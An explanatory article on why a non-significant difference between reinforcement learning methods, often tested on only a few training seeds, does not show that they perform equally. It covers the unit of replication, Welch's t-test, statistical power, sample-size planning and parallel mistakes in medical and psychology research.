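# Why a non-significant difference between learned policies does not show that they perform equally

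## What is being tested when two learned policies are compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. To compare two reinforcement learning methods, researchers usually train each one a few times, average the scores and run a statistical test on the difference. If the p-value is above the customary threshold of 0.05, they often describe the methods as "on par", even when each average comes from only two to five training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe the same habit across machine learning, often with two or three runs per method. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, observe that all the deep reinforcement learning papers in a critical review by Henderson and colleagues used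 five or fewer runs. More cautious wording is also common. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026) report that *TANDEM*, a method for training teams of cooperating agents, is "never significantly worse than any baseline".

The conclusions that a non-significant difference can support depend on the test's inputs, and the same table of scores can be used in two quite different tests.

### Policies, runs and scores

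A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent may be a simulated robot that senses its joint angles and applies torques, or a trading program that reads prices and buys or sells. A training algorithm produces the policy. It typically starts from a neural network with random weights, lets the network act, and adjusts the weights so that actions that lead to reward become more likely.

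Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, name two main sources of chance in training: the random initial weights and the experience each agent happens to encounter, which depends partly on its own earlier choices. A pseudorandom number generator supplies the chance, and a single number, the seed, determines its output. A new seed therefore gives a new policy, even with the same code and settings. A run is one complete training from one seed, followed by an evaluation of the resulting policy. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, add that the seed should differ from run to run and should not be tuned.

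The evaluation consists of episodes. Each episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as one game, and its score is its return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it. Many studies discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps after the first by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. The score of a run is usually the average return over its evaluation episodes.

In finance, "return" instead means the percentage gain on an investment over a day or a month. Trading studies often score a policy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A policy that earns 0.05% a day more than cash, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. Multiplying this by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 0.8, and the annual ratio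 is the one traders usually quote. A study of currency trading, *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026), reports the ratio alongside cumulative return and the largest fall from a peak, and makes its comparisons descriptively, without a hypothesis test.

Below, "seed" always means a training seed, but authors also use the word for randomness unrelated to training. In *The Latent Bridge* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, the seeds vary only the starting state of an Atari game. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a study of trading agents built on large language models, two runs of the same model with different seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, although nobody had retrained the model between runs.

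### Two policies or two training methods

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguished comparing trained classifiers from comparing the algorithms that produce them. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier and sells it as part of the instrument, so it needs to know which of its trained classifiers is the most accurate. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that learns from each user ships the learning algorithm, which produces a different filter for every customer. It therefore needs to know which algorithm tends to produce better filters.

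Patterson and colleagues use an analogy with laboratory rats to make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. One trained agent corresponds to one rat, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed corresponds to a subspecies. Repeatedly timing a single rat in a maze is a poor way to characterize the subspecies.

The invented scores below show how much the results of the two comparisons can differ. Methods A and B each produced five policies, and each policy attempted the task in 100 evaluation episodes. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average return is the share of episodes that succeeded.

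| Seed | Method A, successes in 100 episodes | Method B, successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 63 |
| 2 | 58 | 79 |
| 3 | 74 | 60 |
| 4 | 66 | 72 |
| 5 | 71 | 66 |
| Mean | 70 | 68 |

Suppose a factory has to install one of the two policies from seed 1. Each policy is now fixed and has a true success rate, the share of episodes in which it would succeed over an endless series. Every episode is separate evidence about that rate. The policy from method A scored 81 and the one from method B scored 63. If their true rates were equal, a gap this wide would arise less than once in a hundred such comparisons, so the factory has good reason to install the policy from method A. With seed 2, method B's policy scored 79 and method A's scored 58, so the factory would have equally good reason to choose method B's.

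Neither choice settles which method is better. For that comparison, each run counts as one observation, however many episodes it includes, and the table has five runs per method. The two methods' means differ by 2 points, while method A's runs alone range from 58 to 81. A test on the run scores gives a p-value of 0.71. Pooling the episodes, to compare 350 successes in 500 with 340 in 500, would add no trained policies, yet it would cut the standard error of the difference (a measure of its uncertainty, explained below) from 5.1 points to 2.9.

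Real runs can differ as much as the invented ones. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained robot-arm policies to imitate human demonstrations and tested each saved policy in blocks of ten attempts. When he tested the same policy twice, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. But for one method, Diffusion Policy, two seeds trained on the same 100 demonstrations gave 6 successes in 10 and 0 in 10, and the weaker policy scored 0 again on a repeat test. The exact size of that gap is uncertain with so few attempts. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), a trading baseline trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another, on the same held-out market data and with the same training configuration.

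Some authors now state their unit of replication explicitly. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of learning in competitive games, has 360 game records from two training arms with three seeds each and 60 games per policy, but its comparison has a sample size of three paired training seeds. In one set of robot experiments in *PAVE* (2026), the statistical sample size is likewise three per task and method, although each trained policy completed 100 trials. Other methods apply when the episode is the right unit. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) treat two finished robot policies as having unknown true success rates and each trial as an independent draw. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such comparisons to graded scores, since a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves would both have a success rate of zero.

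Both comparisons are legitimate, but testing two policies, even with many episodes, does not justify conclusions about the methods that produced them. Repeating the evaluation does not solve this problem. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies agents that work in a computer terminal, reports a standard deviation over three complete evaluations of one fixed trained policy and notes that measuring variation between policies would require separate training runs.

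### What a significance test does

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, the statement that the test may reject. For two training methods, the null hypothesis is usually that their mean performances are equal, where each mean covers all possible runs with fresh seeds. For two fixed policies, it concerns the policies' true mean scores. Some tests are one-sided. Snyder and colleagues, for example, use the null hypothesis that the new policy is no better than the old one.

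The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. Otherwise the result is non-significant. Patterson and colleagues warn against reading the p-value as the error rate of the test. Nor does the p-value measure how probable the null hypothesis is, because it is calculated by assuming that hypothesis is true.

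One of the two errors possible in a test is a type I error, which means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. At a significance level of 0.05, this happens in one out of twenty comparisons between equal methods, provided that the assumptions of the test hold. Colas and colleagues produced a type I error in their 2018 paper when they ran the same program under two names, on five seeds each, and obtained a p-value of 0.031 for the difference.

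A type II error is the failure to reject the null hypothesis when a difference exists. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists, or one minus the probability of a type II error. Power depends on the significance level, which the researcher sets directly, and also on the size of the difference, the number of runs and how much their results vary. A paper may report a p-value without mentioning power.

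A confidence interval gives a range of values for the difference instead of a yes-or-no result. If many laboratories repeated the whole experiment with new seeds and each computed a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% describes the method of calculation, since the interval from any single experiment either contains the true difference or does not. When a 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the matching two-sided test has a p-value above 0.05.

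### Welch's t-test on five runs each

Welch's t-test is the usual test for comparing two small sets of runs. Unlike Student's t-test, it does not assume that both methods' results vary equally from seed to seed, which is seldom a safe assumption for two different algorithms. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses it to compare methods with 3 to 10 seeds each.

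For a worked example in the 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues trained two variants of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as motor torques, on a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah. An agent needs some randomness to discover new behavior. One variant adds it to the actions, and the other adds it to the parameters of the policy network. With five seeds each, action noise gave a mean return of 3,523 (standard deviation between runs of 1,341), and parameter noise gave a mean of 4,905 (standard deviation of 990).

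The difference in means is 4,905 − 3,523 = 1,382. Whether this is large depends on how much such a difference would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new seeds. The standard error estimates that variation from the standard deviations *s* and the numbers of runs *N*:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{N_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1341^2}{5} + \frac{990^2}{5}} \approx 745$$

The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, 1,382 / 745 ≈ 1.85, so the observed difference lies 1.85 standard errors from zero.

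If the true standard deviations were known, a normal distribution would show how unusual this is. Here they are themselves estimates from five numbers each, and a low estimate can make an ordinary difference look extreme. The t-distribution allows for this with thicker tails, and its degrees of freedom determine how thick they are. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula approximates them from the two terms under the square root above, about 359,700 for action noise (*v*₁) and 196,000 for parameter noise (*v*₂):

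$$\nu \approx \frac{(v_1 + v_2)^2}{v_1^2/(N_1 - 1) + v_2^2/(N_2 - 1)} \approx 7.4$$

The test has 7.4 degrees of freedom; equal standard deviations would have given 8. At the 0.05 level, a two-sided test rejects the null hypothesis only if the t statistic is above 2.34 or below −2.34. Here it is 1.85, with a p-value of about 0.10, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means is 1,382 ± 2.34 × 745, or about −360 to 3,130.

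The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Five runs are too few to check the shape with any confidence, and Colas and colleagues caution that the scores of learning algorithms may cluster around more than one peak.

### What "equivalent" can mean

The null hypothesis in this example was that the two variants have exactly equal mean returns. Most readers probably do not mean this by "equivalent", since two different algorithms will seldom have the same mean return. An engineer who calls two methods equivalent more likely means that their averages differ by less than some margin that would matter in practice. Someone who wants to swap one policy for another without retesting the system around it may need the much stronger condition that both policies do the same things in the same situations.

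Welch's t-test tests only whether the policies' mean returns are exactly equal. The calculation includes no margin for how large a difference would matter, so the same data give the same p-value whether a difference of 100 points of return would be trivial or serious. The test also doesn't compare behavior. Each run enters as a single number, and a Half-Cheetah policy that runs upright can have the same average return as one that slides on its back.

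## Why does a non-significant difference not show equal performance?

The p-value of 0.10 from five seeds does not show that the two DDPG variants perform the same on Half-Cheetah, and it does not settle which is better or by how much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, about −360 to 3,130 points, includes zero, so the data are compatible with equal performance. They are also compatible with parameter noise having a mean return about 10% lower or 89% higher than action noise's 3,523.

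### The same comparison with ten seeds

Colas and colleagues then compared the variants on ten seeds each. Action noise had a mean return of 3,690 (standard deviation 1,086) and parameter noise 5,323 (standard deviation 1,454). The difference is 1,633 points with a standard error of 574, so the t statistic is 2.85. This exceeds the two-sided threshold of 2.11 for about 16.7 degrees of freedom, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0037, but its rounded means and standard deviations give about 0.011 for a two-sided test. Both values are below 0.05. The recalculated 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 420 to 2,850 points.

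The observed difference grew only moderately, from 1,382 to 1,633 points. Even the original difference would have been significant with the ten-seed standard error. The additional runs made the estimate precise enough for the test to detect a difference of this size. The ten-seed result could still be a type I error, and its interval includes both modest and large advantages, but it contradicts any claim of equal performance based on the first five seeds.

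The result at five seeds also depended on the choice of test. Colas and colleagues applied a second test, the bootstrap, to the same scores. It repeatedly draws new samples of five from each variant's scores, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences in means as a confidence interval. That interval ran from 795 to 2,692 and excluded zero, so the bootstrap test rejected the hypothesis of equal means, which Welch's t-test had not rejected. This rejection deserves little trust, because when the researchers randomly split runs of a single variant into two groups of five, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice its nominal rate. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs. Still, anyone who reads non-rejection as equality would have to conclude from the same scores that the variants were equal according to the t-test and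 different according to the bootstrap.

### What the p-value leaves out

The p-value of 0.10 is calculated by assuming that the means are equal, so it cannot measure support for equality. It also does not show how well a difference of 500 or 2,000 points would fit the same scores, because the calculation uses no other hypothesis.

Suppose we instead tested the null hypothesis that parameter noise is better by exactly 2,764 points, twice the observed difference. The p-value would again be 0.10, because the observed 1,382 is as far from 2,764 as it is from zero. The non-significant result therefore gives no more reason to conclude that the variants are equal than that parameter noise raises the mean return by 78%. Every difference between zero and 2,764 points has a higher p-value than zero does, so it fits the scores better than equality.

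If non-rejection counted as confirmation, a careless experiment would also confirm equality more easily than a careful one. With the same means and number of seeds, the DDPG comparison would have had a p-value of about 0.38 if the standard deviations were twice as large, and about 0.007 if they were half as large. Using fewer seeds also makes rejection less likely. With two seeds per variant and the original standard deviations, the means would have to differ by about 5,500 points for Welch's t-test to reject equality, which is more than the mean return of action noise. A researcher who hoped to call two methods "on par" could make a non-significant result very likely by training each only twice.

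Non-significance also differs from equality in that it is not transitive. If A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C, but two non-significant differences can add up to a significant one. For example, methods A, B and C might have mean scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, with a standard error of 1 for the difference between any two. With enough runs for the normal distribution to apply, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A and B differ by 1.5, as do B and C, so neither difference is significant (p = 0.13). A and C differ by 3, which is significant (p = 0.003). Anyone who treated non-significance as equality would have to conclude that A equals B and B equals C, but A does not equal C.

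This can do damage when a team replaces methods one after another. Suppose the team replaces C with the cheaper B because the two do not differ significantly, and later replaces B with the still cheaper A for the same reason. Each replacement looks harmless in its own test, but the team ends up with a method significantly worse than C.

Some reinforcement learning papers explicitly treat a non-significant result as evidence for the null hypothesis. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares methods with a one-sided Welch's t-test whose null hypothesis is that method A's mean is less than or equal to method B's. It interprets any p-value above 0.05 as showing that A's mean is "statistically significantly less than or equal to" B's. For the five-seed DDPG scores, with parameter noise as A, the one-sided p-value is about 0.052. By that rule, parameter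 noise would be significantly no better than action noise, although it averaged 1,382 points more.

The same researchers correct for multiple comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires the smallest of three p-values to be below 0.0167 instead of 0.05. The correction limits false claims of a difference, but it also makes non-significant results more common, so it does not protect against false claims of no difference.

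### The same error in medicine and psychology

Medical statisticians have long warned against this inference. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, since most such trials have only failed to produce evidence of one. In one of their examples, investigators compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. They calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied only 100. With so few patients, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed, the same chance that a test at the 0.05 level gives when there is no difference. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate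 of up to 20 percentage points.

The misreading can also delay a useful treatment. Of 24 trials that gave clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect. A pooled analysis of the trials found a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland argue that doctors took a long time to appreciate streptokinase's value because most of the individual trials were non-significant.

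Researchers now usually report confidence intervals, but many still ignore them when they draw conclusions. In *A review of high impact journals*, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) examined the abstracts of 50 randomized trials with non-significant main results, published between 2017 and 2020 in four leading medical journals. The trial researchers reported confidence intervals in 48 abstracts, but in 28 (56%) they concluded that the treatments did not differ. In another 19 (38%), they stressed the lack of statistical significance without interpreting it further. They favored one of the treatments in two abstracts and acknowledged that the result was uncertain in only one.

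Hemming and colleagues discuss ORBITA, a trial of a procedure for opening narrowed heart arteries in 230 patients. Exercise time improved by 16.6 seconds more with the procedure than with a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to 42.0 seconds. The investigators had designed the trial to detect an improvement of 30 seconds, which lies inside the interval, yet they reported in their abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time beyond the placebo effect.

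Hemming and colleagues did not check whether each confidence interval excluded differences that would matter to patients, so some of the 28 abstracts' conclusions may have been right. But only four of the 50 abstracts in the review gave any justification for their conclusions, such as the range of the confidence interval.

In psychology, the misreading seems to be even more common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, estimate that about 81% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect, based on 599 such articles. About 5% discussed the possibility that an effect existed and the study had missed it. These figures depend partly on judgment, since the researchers who classified the statements initially agreed on only 79% of them. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results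 in animal cognition research* found a lower share in abstracts, where 18 of 63 interpretations (29%) claimed outright that there was no effect.

### How much evidence a non-significant result provides

The slogan in Altman and Bland's title is too strong if it means that a non-significant result provides no evidence. An essay with the opposite title, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, relies on a rule of probability. Before a test, the probability that a difference exists is a weighted average of its probability after a rejection and its probability after a non-rejection. If a rejection would raise that probability, a non-rejection must lower it. How far the probability falls depends on how likely the test was to detect the difference.

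Bayes' theorem gives the amount. Suppose that two methods either perform equally or differ by a stated amount δ. If they are equal, the test fails to reject with probability 1 − α, where α is the significance level. If they differ by δ, it fails to reject with a probability of one minus its power against δ. A non-significant result therefore changes the odds of equality as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{equal} \mid \text{not rejected})}{P(\delta \mid \text{not rejected})} = \frac{P(\text{equal})}{P(\delta)} \times \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\text{power}}$$

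A significant result multiplies the odds in the other direction by the power divided by α, a ratio that Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, propose as a standard way to judge a planned experiment. At a significance level of 0.05, the two factors are:

| Power against δ | Non-significant result multiplies the odds of equality by | Significant result multiplies the odds of δ by |
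|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 80% | 4.75 | 16 |
| 95% | 19 | 19 |

If someone thinks two policies are 50% likely to be equal, a non-significant result from a test with 20% power should raise that probability only to 54%. With 80% power it would rise to 83%, and with 95% power to 95%. Colas and colleagues estimated that the five-seed DDPG test had roughly 50% power to detect a difference of 1,382 points, so a non-significant result from that test would multiply the odds of equality by about 1.9.

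The test can hardly detect the small differences in the top row of the table. Its power against a difference of a few points on Half-Cheetah is barely above 5%, the rate at which it would reject if the variants were equal. The factor is then almost exactly 1, so a non-significant result barely changes the odds. More runs would increase the power against any given small difference, but some smaller difference would always remain hard to detect. A non-significant result can therefore count against large differences, but it can never distinguish exact equality from a small enough difference. The statistician John Tukey, whom Murphy and colleagues quote, thought exact equality an unrealistic hypothesis anyway, since the effects of two treatments "are always different—for some decimal place".

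The factors in the table also depend only on the result being non-significant, and the actual scores can favor a difference instead. Greenland (2012) warned that high power and non-significance do not imply that the data favor the null hypothesis. For example, suppose a large-sample test has 80% power against a difference of 2.8 standard errors. An observed difference of 1.9 standard errors is not significant, but it is closer to 2.8 than to zero, and it is about four times as likely to arise from a true difference of 2.8 as from equality. The table would give a factor of 4.75 in favor of equality. A blog reply to Greenland, *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), accepts the arithmetic but treats it as a problem only for readers who take a non-significant result as evidence of exactly zero difference.

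*Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, 2023) reports this kind of calculation for 169 non-significant main results from randomized medical trials. The likelihood ratio compared how probable each result was if the treatment had no effect with how probable it was under the effect the investigators had used to plan the trial. This ratio exceeded 10 for 69% of the results and 100 for 52%, and it was below 1, favoring the planned effect, for 9%. Many non-significant trials therefore provide strong evidence against the effect their investigators hoped to find. The p-values were a poor guide to which trials provided such evidence, since their rank correlation with the likelihood ratios was only 0.16.

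These trials had a stated effect and a sample size chosen to detect it, which a comparison of two policies on five seeds often lacks. Even then, the strength of the evidence depends on the stated effect. Two of the trials had almost the same result, with hazard ratios of 0.89 and 0.88 (a hazard ratio below 1 means that harmful events occurred at a lower rate under the new treatment). But their likelihood ratios were 1.05 and 9.6, mainly because the first team had planned for a hazard ratio of 0.79 and the second for a more ambitious 0.70. Evidence against an ambitious target does not rule out a smaller effect that is still worthwhile. Bayesian methods can compare a range of possible differences instead of only two, but they require prior probabilities for those differences.

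### When "accepting" the null hypothesis is justified

Some researchers write that they accept the null hypothesis when a test does not reject it. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), for instance, accepts it whenever the test statistic is no higher than 1.645. But "accept" has a narrow meaning in the theory of testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked for rules of behavior that would seldom lead to errors over a long series of cases, and did not expect a test to reveal whether a particular hypothesis is true. When the test does not reject, their rule allows for "accepting it or remaining in doubt". In a 1950 textbook that Etz (2014) quotes, Neyman wrote that accepting a hypothesis means taking one action rather than another, and does not require believing the hypothesis.

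Such a rule can suit a laboratory that has to run one of the two DDPG variants and already has action noise in its code. The laboratory might keep action noise unless a test favors parameter noise. To judge whether this is a good rule, it needs to know how often the test would prompt a needless switch, which depends on the significance level, and how often the test would miss a worthwhile improvement, which depends on the power. Keeping action noise is a decision about what to run, and it doesn't commit the laboratory to the claim that the variants perform equally.

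Neyman later explained what that stronger claim would require. In a 1955 response to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he called it "a little rash" to trust a hypothesis because a test had failed to reject it, and advised studying the test's power first. Deborah Mayo reproduces the passage in her blog post *Neyman, Power, and Severity* (2014). According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Neyman wrote two years later that a decision in favor of the null hypothesis is as well justified as a decision against it only if the test had a probability of at least about 0.95 of detecting an appreciable error in the hypothesis. The odds calculation is consistent with this, since at a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 95%, non-significant and significant results both change the odds by a factor of 19.

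Mayo and Spanos refine this condition by using the observed result as well as the test's threshold. On their account, data support the claim that a difference is below some bound if a true difference as large as the bound would very probably have produced a larger difference than the one observed. In their example, the null hypothesis is that a mean is at most 12, the standard error is 0.2, and the test rejects if the observed mean is above 12.4. An observed mean of 12.3 is therefore not significant, but it is poor evidence that the true mean is at most 12.1, because a true mean of 12.1 would produce an observed mean above 12.3 only 16% of the time. It is strong evidence for the much weaker claim that the true mean is at most 13.

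By the same reasoning, the five-seed DDPG scores give poor support to the claim that parameter noise is better by less than 500 points. If its true advantage were 500 points, only about 14% of experiments would show a difference above 1,382. For that figure to reach 97.5%, the bound has to rise to about 3,130 points, the upper end of the confidence interval. An advantage that large would nearly double the return.

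## How often does a test with few runs miss a real difference?

A non-significant result is evidence against a difference only if the test would probably have detected it. A researcher with a reasonable guess at the standard deviation between runs can calculate the probability of detection, called the power, before training anything.

### From the difference to the number of runs

If two methods have *n* runs each, the scores of both vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, and their true means differ by δ, then the observed difference in means varies around δ with a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). With enough runs, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

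If δ happens to equal 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference falls short of the threshold half of the time, so the power is 50%. For a power of 80%, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. In general,

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}} - z_{1-\alpha/2}\right)$$

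where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* with subscript *q* is the value below which a share *q* of that distribution lies. The formula ignores rejections in the wrong direction, which are rare unless δ is very small. Solving for *n* gives the usual planning formula:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{\delta^2}$$

At a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 80%, this comes to about 15.7 × (σ/δ)². Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per method, and half a standard deviation takes 63. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs because the standard error must also be halved, and it shrinks only with the square root of *n*.

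The same pattern appears in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory in small grid worlds. One of its measures is the share of seeds on which an agent learns the task at all. A paired test with 80% power needs 93 seeds to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in that share and 369 to detect a 5-point difference.

Stricter requirements also increase the number of runs needed. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 95% power, the level Neyman wanted before trusting a decision in favor of the null hypothesis, takes 26 runs per method. Colas and colleagues recommend a significance level below 0.05, such as 0.01, because Welch's t-test produces slightly too many false positives when scores are far from normally distributed. Keeping the power at 80% takes about one and a half times as many runs at 0.01 as at 0.05.

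The planning formula is slightly optimistic for small experiments because it assumes σ is known. The table below instead uses the noncentral t-distribution, which describes how the t statistic varies when the true difference is not zero. The table gives the power of a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level for normally distributed scores with equal standard deviations.

| Runs per method | True difference of 0.5 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
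|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 46% |
| 5 | 11% | 29% | 79% |
| 10 | 19% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% | over 99% |
| 50 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

With five runs per method, the test misses a difference of one standard deviation 71% of the time. Power rises just above 80% with 17 runs, one more than the formula gives. Welch's t-test has almost the same power with five or more runs but less with three. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, it detected a difference of two standard deviations only 37% of the time with three runs. These figures changed little when scores clustered around two peaks. Welch's test then detected a difference of one standard deviation in 23% of simulated experiments with five runs and 54% with ten.

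Well-known algorithms can differ by about one standard deviation. Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms for continuous control, 192 times each on Half-Cheetah and found that SAC's mean was 0.93 standard deviations higher. A comparison with five runs each would miss that difference about three-quarters of the time. Colas and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 runs would give 80% power, but the calculation behind the table gives about 20.

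### The DDPG comparison

In the DDPG example, the observed difference of 1,382 points was about 1.2 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues calculated that a test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. They assumed a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and therefore has a lower threshold, but the p-value of 0.10 came from a two-sided test. With the two-sided threshold, their method gives a miss rate of about 68% with five seeds. Their method is approximate because it shifts an ordinary t-distribution sideways. The noncentral t-distribution gives two-sided miss rates of about 63% with five seeds and 31% with ten.

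The two-sided test thus had a power of about 37% to detect a difference of 1,382 points. Its non-significant result multiplies by about 1.5 the odds that the policies perform equally rather than differ by that much. This is even weaker evidence than the factor of 1.9 based on the one-tailed figure.

When the standard deviations differ, the planning formula uses the sum of the two variances in place of 2σ². For 80% power against 1,382 points it gives 12 seeds per variant, or 13 after allowing for the t-distribution. Smaller differences quickly become expensive:

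| True difference in mean return | Seeds per variant for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1,382 points | 12 |
| 691 points | 46 |
| 500 points | 88 |
| 352 points (10% of action noise's mean) | 176 |

The calculation can also start from the number of runs and give the difference they could detect. Five seeds per variant give 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 2,400 points, more than two thirds of action noise's mean return. The experiment would usually have missed an advantage of 1,000 points, which would matter to most people who use these algorithms.

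### A budget for language models

The number of seeds also matters for language models, where a single run can be expensive. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies the planning formula to post-training, the stage in which developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text. The standard deviation between seeds in Verma's experiments was about 5 percentage points of accuracy. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power at the usual 0.05 significance level therefore takes 16 seeds per method, while a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99.

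Verma uses these numbers mainly to warn against believing small reported gains, but they apply equally to reports of no difference. With three seeds per method, a test would detect a real 5-point gain 16% of the time and a real 2-point gain about 7% of the time. A developer who found no significant loss after switching to a cheaper training method could easily have lost 5 points of accuracy.

Reducing the variation between runs can take less compute than adding runs, because the required number of runs depends on the square of σ. Verma reports that storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds required in one case from 56 to about 7. The calculated number is only right if σ measures variation between complete training runs rather than, say, between checkpoints of a single run.

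### Where the standard deviation and the difference come from

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot experiment with about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation. The researcher separately decides on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If each run of one method is paired with a run of the other, the relevant standard deviation is that of the differences within pairs.

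A small pilot often underestimates the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues found that an estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In their example, a one-tailed test needs 17 runs to detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations with 80% power. A researcher whose pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would plan only 7 runs, and the actual power would be a little under 50%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the sample-size formula gives.

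The DDPG scores show how unstable such estimates are. Action noise had the larger standard deviation with five seeds but the smaller one with ten. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not.

*CRAX* also concludes that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks, since the average confidence interval has already narrowed considerably by the fifth. The value of extra seeds depends on how much the methods differ. Five runs per method are usually enough to detect a difference of two standard deviations, but for a difference of one, going from five runs to twenty raises the power from 29% to 87%.

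Researchers should choose the difference they plan to detect based on the purpose of the comparison. In a medical example from Lenth (2001), *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, researchers want to detect a 15 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure and know from earlier work that the standard deviation is about 20 mm Hg. Because the target is in mm Hg, a doctor can judge whether it is large enough to matter. A one-sided test with 80% power needs about 22 patients per group to detect it.

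Planning around the difference seen in a pilot is riskier. Colas and colleagues chose ten seeds because that number gave enough power to detect the observed difference of 1,382 points. But the first five seeds did not rule out a true difference half as large, which a two-sided test with ten seeds would detect only about one time in four. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) discusses a psychology study with an estimated effect of 0.43 standard deviations and a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.80. A study of the same size would have 6% power if the true effect were at the bottom of that interval and 99% power if it were at the top.

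Significant results from small experiments are especially poor guides to the size of a difference. With the five-seed standard error of 745, the DDPG difference would have been significant only above about 1,740 points. If the true difference was 1,382, any significant result favoring parameter noise at that standard error would have overstated it. A researcher who used such a result to plan the next experiment would have chosen too few seeds.

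### Tests that cannot reject

Some tests have no power with very few runs. The Mann–Whitney test, a popular choice when scores are not normally distributed, uses only the ranks of the scores and ignores their sizes. With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the methods, all equally likely if the methods are equal. The result is most extreme when all three runs of one method beat all three of the other. This happens in two of the 20 ways, one for each method, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The test therefore cannot reject at the 0.05 level, however far apart the two methods' scores are.

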